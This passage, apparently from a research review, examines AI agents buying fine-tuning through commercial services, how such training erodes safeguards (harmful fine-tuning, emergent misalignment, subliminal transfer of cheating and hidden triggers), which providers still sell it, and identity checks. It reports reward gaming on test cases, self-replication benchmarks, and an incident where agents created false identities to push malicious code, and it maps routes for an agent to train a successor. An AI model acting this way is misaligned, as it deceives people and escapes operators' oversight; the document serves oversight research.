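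Of the four, Pioneer Agent comes closest to fine-tuning through a commercial provider, because it trains its text-generating models on Tinker. It shows that an agent using such a service can analyse errors, write corrective examples, retrain, and reject the new model if it breaks too much of what worked before.

SIA's main result is harder to trust. On a test of matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges, changes to the program around the model raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training the model then raised it to 70.1%. But the model earned its training rewards by writing scripts that ran on the same test cases used for the final score, so the 70.1% probably overstates how well it would do on new cases.

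The result on a second SIA task, writing fast GPU code, is more solid because it is measured by running time. Training cut the time from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017, compared with a previous best of 1,161. Hebbar and colleagues warn that both kinds of change are optimized against the same scoring program, so a high score may not hold under different conditions.

### Services that run the job on request

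An agent may not need these skills if it can buy them. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Agent Overview* describes a hosted assistant that takes requests in plain English, such as to spend under $5 training a model that sorts support tickets into 12 categories. The assistant inspects the customer's data, proposes a base model, training method and settings, estimates the cost, and waits for approval before spending anything. After approval, it usually tries three sets of settings in short runs, pauses again, trains on the full data with the best settings, tests the model and makes it available. It offers supervised and preference-based training but not reinforcement fine-tuning.

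The customer can be another agent. Fireworks AI publishes instructions that let Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other coding agents open a session with an API key, receive the assistant's questions and send back answers. The instructions require the coding agent to confirm with its user before answering. But Fireworks AI receives the answer as text sent with the agent's key, which doesn't prove that a person approved it.

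The approval step is also specific to this product. Fireworks AI sells training on the same machines through its Managed Fine-Tuning service, which it recommends for fully automated work without human approval. Customers submit jobs to that service directly. In Microsoft's example, a single web request with a key starts a job, also without waiting for a person's approval. The agent in Hugging Face's tutorial waits for approval, but this depends on the agent itself stopping to ask. An operator who wants a person to approve every job therefore has to control which services the agent's keys can reach.

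### Which parts of the job are within reach

Buying training from a provider should be easier than running it on a bare GPU. The provider supplies working training software and usually hosts the tuned model, so the agent avoids some technical faults, such as the missing file that stopped Opus 4.5's tuned model from loading. Yu and colleagues found that removing their standard training procedure lowered GPT-5.4's score with Qwen3-4B by 12.4 points, more than removing any other procedure. That figure is probably too high, since the agent then scored lower than it did with no procedures at all, but a provider's software would make up for the missing procedure. Nearly all the agents in PostTrainBench relied on supervised fine-tuning, which an agent can order from a provider with a data file and a few settings.

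Agents in early 2026 could already find public data, format it, write more examples, train on the data and recover from ordinary errors. This was sometimes enough to beat the model's developers when the goal was a narrow skill that a program could score. The agents were much weaker at improving a model broadly. They also had trouble working out why a tuned model had failed, and most retries didn't help. In one set of AutoTrainess runs, the agent sent models for testing 111 times and kept seven improvements. A provider would see this as a long series of jobs, many starting from an earlier tuned model.

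People supplied the task in all these experiments and the scoring method in nearly all of them. An agent would need a good test of its own work to get better at it. Fireworks AI's assistant can write a scoring program on request, but by default it checks only how well the tuned model predicts held-out examples from the customer's data. If that data is poor, a model can score well and still have learned the wrong thing.

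It is also unclear whether an agent can improve a model as capable as itself. Much of the gain in PostTrainBench came from teaching untrained models to answer in the right format, which an agent's own model can already do. FT-Agent and SIA started from models that could follow instructions, but trained each for a single task. An agent with an account and a clear test could probably commission a cheap specialist model today, but these experiments give much less reason to think it could commission a successor that matches it across the range of its work.

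## How fine-tuning through an API can damage a model's safeguards

The agents in these experiments judged a tuned model mainly by its score on one task, which does not measure whether the model still refuses to help with a crime or still tells the truth. Developers train these behaviors into the same weights that fine-tuning changes, so a customer can weaken them on purpose or without noticing.

### Deliberate damage

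The best-known demonstration is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.3% with 50.

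None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised a few bad answers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief by the same team (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the training removed guardrails and exposed behaviour the model was already capable of. This is plausible, because 10 examples are far too few to teach a model a new skill such as writing malware.

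These figures are out of date, so the 88.8% is a poor guide to what would happen with a current model. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing them, and the company now tests tuned models before customers can use them. Newer models also vary more in how they respond. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of attack on recent open-weight models and found that success depended heavily on the model and that some older attacks had lost much of their effect.

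### Accidental damage from ordinary data

Qi and colleagues also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Researchers use them to make models more useful, and nothing about them is meant to cause harm. The harmfulness rate rose in every case:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
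|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.

Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may work against its habit of refusing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further explanations from later research, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, which would make that training easy to disturb.

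The training settings also affect how much damage fine-tuning does. With Llama-2, larger training steps and smaller batches (fewer examples processed at once) generally did more damage, while extra passes through the data did not always add to it. An agent that commissions a job chooses these settings to raise its task score, and may choose badly, as the model in Cheong and colleagues' experiment once did. A poor choice could weaken the model's refusals even if it doesn't spoil the task score.

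The damage also varied by type of harm. After training on ordinary data, safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones, so a model could still refuse to discuss weapons but help with a scam. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a customer who tunes a model for a school app without realising that the tuning has removed its safety measures.

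### Models that train on their own tasks

Qi and colleagues used published datasets, whereas an agent may write its own. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models before and after training on data the models had generated themselves. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. In another, AgentGen, it invents environments and then planning tasks to carry out in them. Every model scored lower on safety tests after training, although nobody had added anything harmful to the training data.

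Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero on two seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps to see when safety declined. The decline was gradual, so a single bad batch of data probably didn't cause it.

SEAgent, a system that operates a computer and practises tasks it has recently failed, also lost safeguards during training. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing websites, but after training it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites. This test is closer to a working agent's situation than the Absolute-Zero tests, some of which started from models that had never been trained as assistants and so had fewer safeguards to lose.

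An operator can't prevent this kind of decline just by forbidding fine-tuning. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder-480B received notes distilled from its earlier programming work, with no change to its weights, and its refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe after learning from harmless experience, and that experience of carrying out tasks was a key cause. A record made up mostly of completed tasks contains few examples of when to stop.

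### A narrow fault that spreads

A model that has lost its refusals does harm when someone asks it to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers nobody asked for, an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws, it began giving such answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

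The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so the flaws in the code caused the change rather than training on code in general.

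Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on a single pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

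GPT-4o again became misaligned, and the largest change was 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of the two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the pattern is based on very few large models. One of the three models that showed the effect only once was the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without assistant training, which is just as large.

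Small models are also vulnerable when the training data is closer to the harm being tested. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned. This is less surprising than the result with code, because some of the test sentences also concern people's safety. Seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a general test, which is better evidence that the damage had spread.

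Domingues and colleagues tried to separate these effects with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways, so an operator who checked for one kind of fault could miss another.

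An agent could cause this by accident if it wrote coding examples and did not notice their security flaws. It is unclear how likely this is. Every example in Betley and colleagues' data was flawed, and a few flawed examples among many sound ones would probably have a weaker effect.

### Why the fault spreads

Domingues and colleagues group the explanations into three kinds. The first is that a model learns to imitate many sorts of character from its original training text, and narrow training on bad examples strengthens a malicious one. The second is that the effect comes from what the data implies about its purpose, since code that leaves its user exposed without warning suggests an intention to harm. The third is that the effect comes from the training process, for instance from training for too long.

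Several findings support the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training and found that it predicted how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately tuned models and found that three of the five components most closely tied to misalignment were in the same place in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues directly for this idea.

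Schreiber and Goldstein favour the third. They tested their models every five steps during training on insecure code, and on average a model had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. Stopping early would have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven cases where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They could not inspect GPT-4o partway through training, so they reduced its learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

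If overtraining is the cause, an agent that watches only its task score will struggle to avoid it. The agent will keep training while the score is still rising, and in these runs misalignment started during the last few points of improvement. But overtraining can't fully explain the misalignment. With the medical data, it appeared after the model had learned about 39% of the task, and stopping early never avoided it without losing more than a tenth of the skill.

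The evidence is also less settled than one might expect from the number of papers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples could realign a misaligned model almost immediately. This result turned out to depend largely on a difference in answer length, and once the lengths matched, the model could be made misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different data, models and settings, so nobody has been able to test them properly against one another.

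### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training data in these experiments contained either visible faults or ordinary instructions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. An agent that writes training data may therefore pass on more than it or its operator intended.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the experimenters fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it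 may answer "cat" much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's API. Nief and colleagues measured it in Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 lists of numbers for each run. In their test with wolves, the untrained model mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers, compared with 50.4% for the best-performing student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt.

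*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one proposed explanation, in which the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, slightly changing which numbers it picks. A student learning to pick the same numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Other researchers found that most of the effect comes from the few places in the lists where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers.

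This would also explain the main condition, that teacher and student normally have to share a base model. In a different model, the same choice of numbers need not correspond to the same internal shift. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated everyday questions, and trained other models on the answers. When the student was the same Qwen model, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a different LoRA set-up. Nvidia's Nemotron model, trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before.

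An agent that trains a copy of itself therefore meets the condition, and one that trains a different successor usually does not. SEAL and OpenAI's example script for gpt-4.1-mini both meet it, but Claude training a Llama model does not. The condition has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's answers covered a broad range of subjects. Any student can also learn a fault that is plainly visible in the training text.

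The trait can come from the agent's system prompt rather than its weights, as it did in the cat experiment. A working agent's prompt contains instructions, a role and the history of its current task. If the agent writes training data with all of this in context, a temporary instruction could have a lasting effect on the copy. Nobody appears to have tested this with a working agent.

### How far subliminal learning goes

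Most of the early experiments concerned trivial preferences. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a teacher model could also pass more serious traits to its students. They altered a Qwen model so that it cheated in a chess game it could win only by hacking, then trained student models on number lists it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher model learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although their training data contained only numbers.

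These two results depended on more information than a data file normally contains. The students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens, whereas an ordinary supervised job uses only the text the teacher wrote. With text alone, the French habit peaked at 17.0% and needed 4.5 million examples instead of 90,000. The letter-counting result came from text alone, with 11,000 examples, so an ordinary job can transmit some traits. Dubiński and colleagues did not try to establish how much this matters in commercial practice.

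Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the system prompt and on the LoRA rank (the narrow dimension of the two added matrices), and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when they removed the system prompt it had been trained with. Neither limit protects an operator much, because Tinker and other services train with LoRA, and an agent would probably run its copy under the same system prompt as before.

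A trait can also survive several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then used lists of numbers it wrote to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The researchers chose two of their three starting teachers for producing plenty of usable data, so a typical chain might preserve less of the preference. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a trace of the preference.

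The student may also end up with a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often moved towards a related colour, sometimes more strongly than towards the teacher's own. So an operator who knew exactly what an agent's prompt contained could still look for the wrong change in the agent's copy.

### What an operator could lose

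The customer-service agent described earlier was told by its operator to reduce its error rate. Suppose it writes a few hundred examples of requests it resolved, orders a fine-tuning job on its own model and switches to the result. The operator, who asked only for fewer errors, sees the error rate fall. But because the examples all show the agent doing what a customer asked, the new model may now also help a caller who is trying to get into someone else's account. It may also have become less wary of phishing links or less truthful, and it may have learned part of an instruction that was meant for one afternoon.

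Researchers have shown some of these effects on a commercial fine-tuning service, and others only on open-weight models in a laboratory:

| Effect | Commercial service | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals after training on ordinary data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| Lower safety after training on self-generated tasks | Not shown | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-70B and UI-TARS-7B models |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and others |
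| Subliminal transfer of a preference | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B |
| Subliminal transfer of a skill, a hidden trigger or cheating | Not shown | Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models |

All the commercial results come from OpenAI's service, which is closing to new jobs, and from models the company has since replaced. In each case, people designed and ordered the training. The second row is the closest match to an agent improving itself, and it may be absent from commercial services only because nobody has tried it there. Shao and colleagues' models became less safe through the same kind of weight updates a provider sells.

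## Which models customers can still fine-tune

An agent can buy such an update only for a model that some provider will fine-tune. The choice of models narrowed during 2026, mainly because OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, which was used for all the commercial results above.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three stages for ending new fine-tuning jobs. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting them from all organisations. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

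Whether an agent can order a fine-tuning job from OpenAI depends on its operator's history with the company. OpenAI requires recent use of a tuned model, so an agent at a company that has run a tuned support model all year could still order a job in December 2026. A new account can't qualify by waiting, because new customers have no way to get a tuned model. Until January, agents can therefore order jobs only through established accounts, where one more job is least likely to look odd.

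OpenAI offers only older models for fine-tuning. In August, its *Model optimization* page listed GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised and preference-based fine-tuning, GPT-4o for training with images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. It listed no models from the GPT-5 family or later, and *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI will add no models during the wind-down.

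The list has shrunk since August. OpenAI set 23 October as the shutdown date for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, including their tuned versions, and o4-mini was the only model for which it sold reinforcement fine-tuning. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from its API on 14 January 2027, along with every tuned version. A customer who orders a job just before the 6 January deadline will have the resulting model for little more than a week. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging to buy dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that everyone else will have no OpenAI base model to retrain on.

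A provider keeps a lot of control over a fine-tuned closed model. The customer never holds the weights, so when OpenAI switches off GPT-4.1, it also switches off every variant that customers or their agents made from it.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI gave commercial reasons in an email to developers that Sawers quotes. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

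The developers Sawers quotes give similar explanations. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model good context and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, says a few companies train models more than ever, with their own specialists and GPU clusters, while most developers now improve the program around the model. One customer on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

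The October announcement is harder to explain. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster, but this time it gave three months. OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement, and the short notice alone is not enough evidence to infer a safety motive.

An overseer should therefore not treat the closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service as a safeguard. OpenAI's stated reasons have nothing to do with agents ordering jobs, and a company that stopped selling fine-tuning because fewer customers needed it could start again if demand returned.

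### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Microsoft Foundry, and it was expanding this business while OpenAI was leaving it. In April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI closed its service to new customers, Microsoft let customers order o4-mini fine-tuning jobs from 13 of its cloud regions. In its May update, Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was leaving its trial phase, although access remained restricted.

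GPT-5 is the most recent OpenAI model on Foundry's list. Customers can fine-tune it only by invitation, which they have to request from their Microsoft contact. An agent working for an invited customer could write both the training questions and the grader, which can be a Python program of up to 256 KB. The version on offer dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will remove it from its own API on 11 December 2026.

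Foundry pauses a reinforcement job once training and grading have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest saved version of the model or resume the job with no further cost limit from Microsoft. The pause protects customers from one kind of unexpectedly large bill but does little to restrain an agent, because each of the individual jobs priced earlier would have cost far less than $5,000.

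Microsoft will also support some older models on Foundry after OpenAI stops supporting them. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could keep training both models until at least the end of September 2026. Microsoft will host the tuned versions until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts down the ones it hosts. For the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, Microsoft plans to sell training until it retires the base model, and to host the tuned versions for another year.

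An operator who checked only OpenAI's documentation could wrongly conclude that its agent's model can't be fine-tuned. The developer may have stopped selling fine-tuning for that model while another host still sells it. Fine-tuning can also become available later, as it did for GPT-5, which OpenAI's own list of fine-tunable models never included.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also lists four open-weight models: Mistral AI's Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. All four are in preview and support only supervised fine-tuning. Customers can fine-tune an OpenAI model on Foundry in successive rounds, but Microsoft does not support this for the open-weight models. An agent could therefore use one of these models to order a small successor, but could not have that successor fine-tuned again on Foundry.

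The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft announced at a conference in November 2026 that it would license its models' weights to customers who want to fine-tune them. Microsoft claims that one of these, the specialised coding model MAI Code 2, delivers 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40% of the price. The claim rests on selected benchmarks, but if it is roughly right, licensed customers will be able to fine-tune a coding model much closer to the best closed ones than GPT-5 is. How much use an agent could make of this will depend on who gets a licence and where they are allowed to run the training.

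### Google, Amazon and the open-weight services

Google and Amazon were also still selling fine-tuning of closed models in May 2026. According to Sawers, enterprise customers could tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, the company's platform for AI developers, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock.

Fine-tuning one model in a family does not change the others, so an operator needs fine-tuning to be available for the exact model its agent runs on. Amazon began selling fine-tuning for Claude models in 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, then the smallest model in Anthropic's range. Tuning that model would not change an agent that runs on Claude Opus 5.5.

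Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, Together AI and Fireworks AI mostly train open-weight models, which they can do without permission from a closed model's developer. Together AI accepts fine-tuning jobs in much the same way as OpenAI.

Tinker gives the customer more control. The customer's own program runs the training procedure on an ordinary computer and uses Thinking Machines' GPUs for the heavy calculation. The program sends a small batch of examples, and the service calculates how to change the adapter's weights to fit them better. The program then has the service apply the change and sends the next batch. Between batches, it can generate sample answers with the partly trained model or save a copy of the adapter to return to later.

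Because the customer writes the training procedure, Tinker can support almost any training method, including reinforcement learning loops like SEAL's. An agent that can write code can design its own method. Small jobs cost little on Tinker because adapters let many customers share one copy of a large model, so nobody has to rent a whole cluster for a few minutes of training.

The design also changes what the provider can see before training begins. OpenAI has the complete data file by then, but Tinker's customers can choose the next batch after seeing how the model responded to the last one, so a complete file may not exist until training has finished.

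Customers of Tinker, Together AI and Fireworks AI have also been able to download the weights they train, at least when the base model is open-weight. They can then run the tuned model on other machines, where the provider can no longer monitor it or switch it off.

The table sets out what each service offers. The Microsoft entries reflect its documentation from May and June 2026.

| Service | Models customers can tune | Who may order training | Can customers download the tuned weights? |
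|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o | Recent users of tuned models, until 6 January 2027 | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, older OpenAI models, four open-weight models | Azure customers; GPT-5 by invitation | Not for OpenAI models |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Enterprise customers | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Enterprise customers | No |
| Tinker | Inkling, Qwen3-8B and others | Paying customers | Yes, for open-weight models |
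| Together AI | Open-weight models | Paying customers | Yes |
| Fireworks AI | Mostly open-weight models | Paying customers | Yes, for open-weight models |

### Changing itself or training a successor

Suppose the customer-service agent from earlier runs on GPT-4.1, and its operator has been using a fine-tuned OpenAI model all year. The agent can order a fine-tuning job on its own model until 6 January. The operator has to move it to a newer model by 14 January, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, which it doesn't offer for fine-tuning. If the operator switches to Luna and no other host offers fine-tuning for it, the agent can no longer buy a change to itself, even with a large budget, the operator's full permission and no rule against agents doing so.

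The same agent could still order training for an open-weight model from Tinker, Together AI or Fireworks AI and hand its work over to the tuned model. A developer that refuses to sell training for its own model protects that model's weights and safeguards. It has no technical means of stopping an agent that runs on the model from training a different one through another company, although its contract terms may forbid this. Such refusals therefore do much more to prevent an agent from tuning itself than to prevent it from training a successor.

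The successor would probably be less capable than the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind. Estimates like this average benchmark scores across many kinds of task, and developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests. The gap could be wider on long tasks, where an agent has to recover from its own mistakes. The strongest open-weight models are also very large, and not every service will train them.

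An operator should compare the successor with the agent's own model, which is often not the newest. By Epoch AI's estimate, an agent running on the best closed model of a year ago could now start fine-tuning from an open-weight model stronger than its own. For a narrow job, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones may not matter. A customer-service company might need little more than function calling to handle routine requests, and agents have already tuned small models to beat the developers' own versions at function calling.

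Refusing to sell training for closed models has some safety value apart from the difference in ability. An agent that fine-tunes its own model starts with a copy that has its abilities, habits and any hidden preferences. A successor built on another developer's model starts with different habits, and subliminal learning mostly fails when the two models don't share a base. To pass on an aim, the agent would then usually have to write it into the training text, where a person or a screening program might notice it.

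An agent that runs on an open-weight model can buy a modified copy of itself from any service that trains that model, as the Inkling agent did from Tinker. An operator who wants to rule out self-tuning could choose a closed model that nobody sells fine-tuning for, then periodically check whether any of the model's hosts has started selling it.

### Training on rented machines

If every fine-tuning service refused an agent's jobs, the agent could still download an open-weight model and train it on a rented GPU. This takes more skill than submitting a job to a service, but the stronger agents in PostTrainBench managed it. No fine-tuning provider is involved, so nobody screens the data or tests the tuned model unless the operator or the GPU rental company does.

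Money is a bigger obstacle for large models. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights and takes up about 1,340 gigabytes, so the agent would need at least 17 H100s just to hold it, and the skill to divide the training among them. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour for an H100, so 17 would cost $136 an hour. A compressed format would reduce the number of GPUs, but the agent would still need more than one.

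The tuned model also has to run somewhere. A service can spread the cost over many customers, but an agent that rents its own machine pays for every hour, even when the model is idle. A single H100 left on at the same rate costs $192 a day, or about $5,800 a month. An operator would be much more likely to notice that charge than a 30-cent training run.

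## Checking who is asking: identity, payment and the agent's permissions

An agent needs an account and a way to pay, whether it rents a machine or buys from a fine-tuning service. A provider's identity checks may stop it from opening its own account, but they don't stop it from using its operator's, because the operator has already passed them. What the agent can order on that account depends on the permissions the operator has given it.

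### Opening a new account

The first checks are light. OpenAI requires a working phone number for an account's first API key but not for later ones, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. Fine-tuning also requires a way to pay. WSO2's *Setup Guide*, for a product that connects other software to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, specifies a paid billing plan. For tuning Gemini, HexDocs' *Model Fine-Tuning Guide* specifies a Google Cloud project with billing enabled.

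A phone number and a payment method show that somebody can receive a code and pay the bill, but not who that is or whether a person decided to place the order. An operator who gives an agent a phone number and a payment card for other errands has already given it what these checks require.

OpenAI may ask for more information before a customer can use certain models or features. Its *API Organization Verification* describes two kinds of check. Business verification covers the organisation's legal name and address and, if OpenAI requests them, a registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant is authorised to apply. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the organisation for risk. Identity verification requires a person to photograph an original government-issued ID and may also require a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital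 IDs.

An agent has no passport, so it can't honestly pass the identity check without a person's help. The business check mainly establishes that the company exists, and only the request for evidence of authority is about who is applying.

Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block anyone who tries to verify more. The rule was looser at first. In April 2025, Singh reported in *Business Standard* that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and that OpenAI said it aimed to reduce unsafe use of its models. The stricter limit makes it harder to keep replacing banned accounts with new ones.

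Identity verification is a limited check on fine-tuning. OpenAI requires it only for some products, and a customer who fails keeps the access the account already had. It also applies to the account, so OpenAI doesn't repeat it for each job. For now, OpenAI's decision to stop taking new fine-tuning customers matters more, because even a verified new account can't order a job.

An invitation, such as Microsoft requires for GPT-5 fine-tuning, is harder for an agent to obtain by itself, because the provider chooses the customer. Thinking Machines first offered Tinker to researchers and developers through a waitlist, but SiliconANGLE reported that it became generally available in December 2025. A waitlist for a new product probably serves to manage demand, so an overseer shouldn't expect it to last. An invitation also covers the whole company, including any agent already working under its account.

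### How agents have fared at identity checks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures some of the skills an agent would need to open an account. Its RepliBench tests concern self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines over the internet. The tasks include passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services use to verify identity, and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

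The 60% figure covers all 11 tasks, so it isn't a success rate for identity checks. The models did best at simplified versions of getting computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. This pattern is more worrying for fine-tuning than for self-replication. The provider does the training and usually hosts the result, so an agent that buys fine-tuning can skip the steps the models found hardest.

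However, real checks are harder than the simplified ones, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a model with a perfect score wouldn't necessarily attempt self-replication spontaneously. The results are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger models.

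In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had used false identities without anyone telling them to. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network while having access to the real internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

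In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real harm. One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

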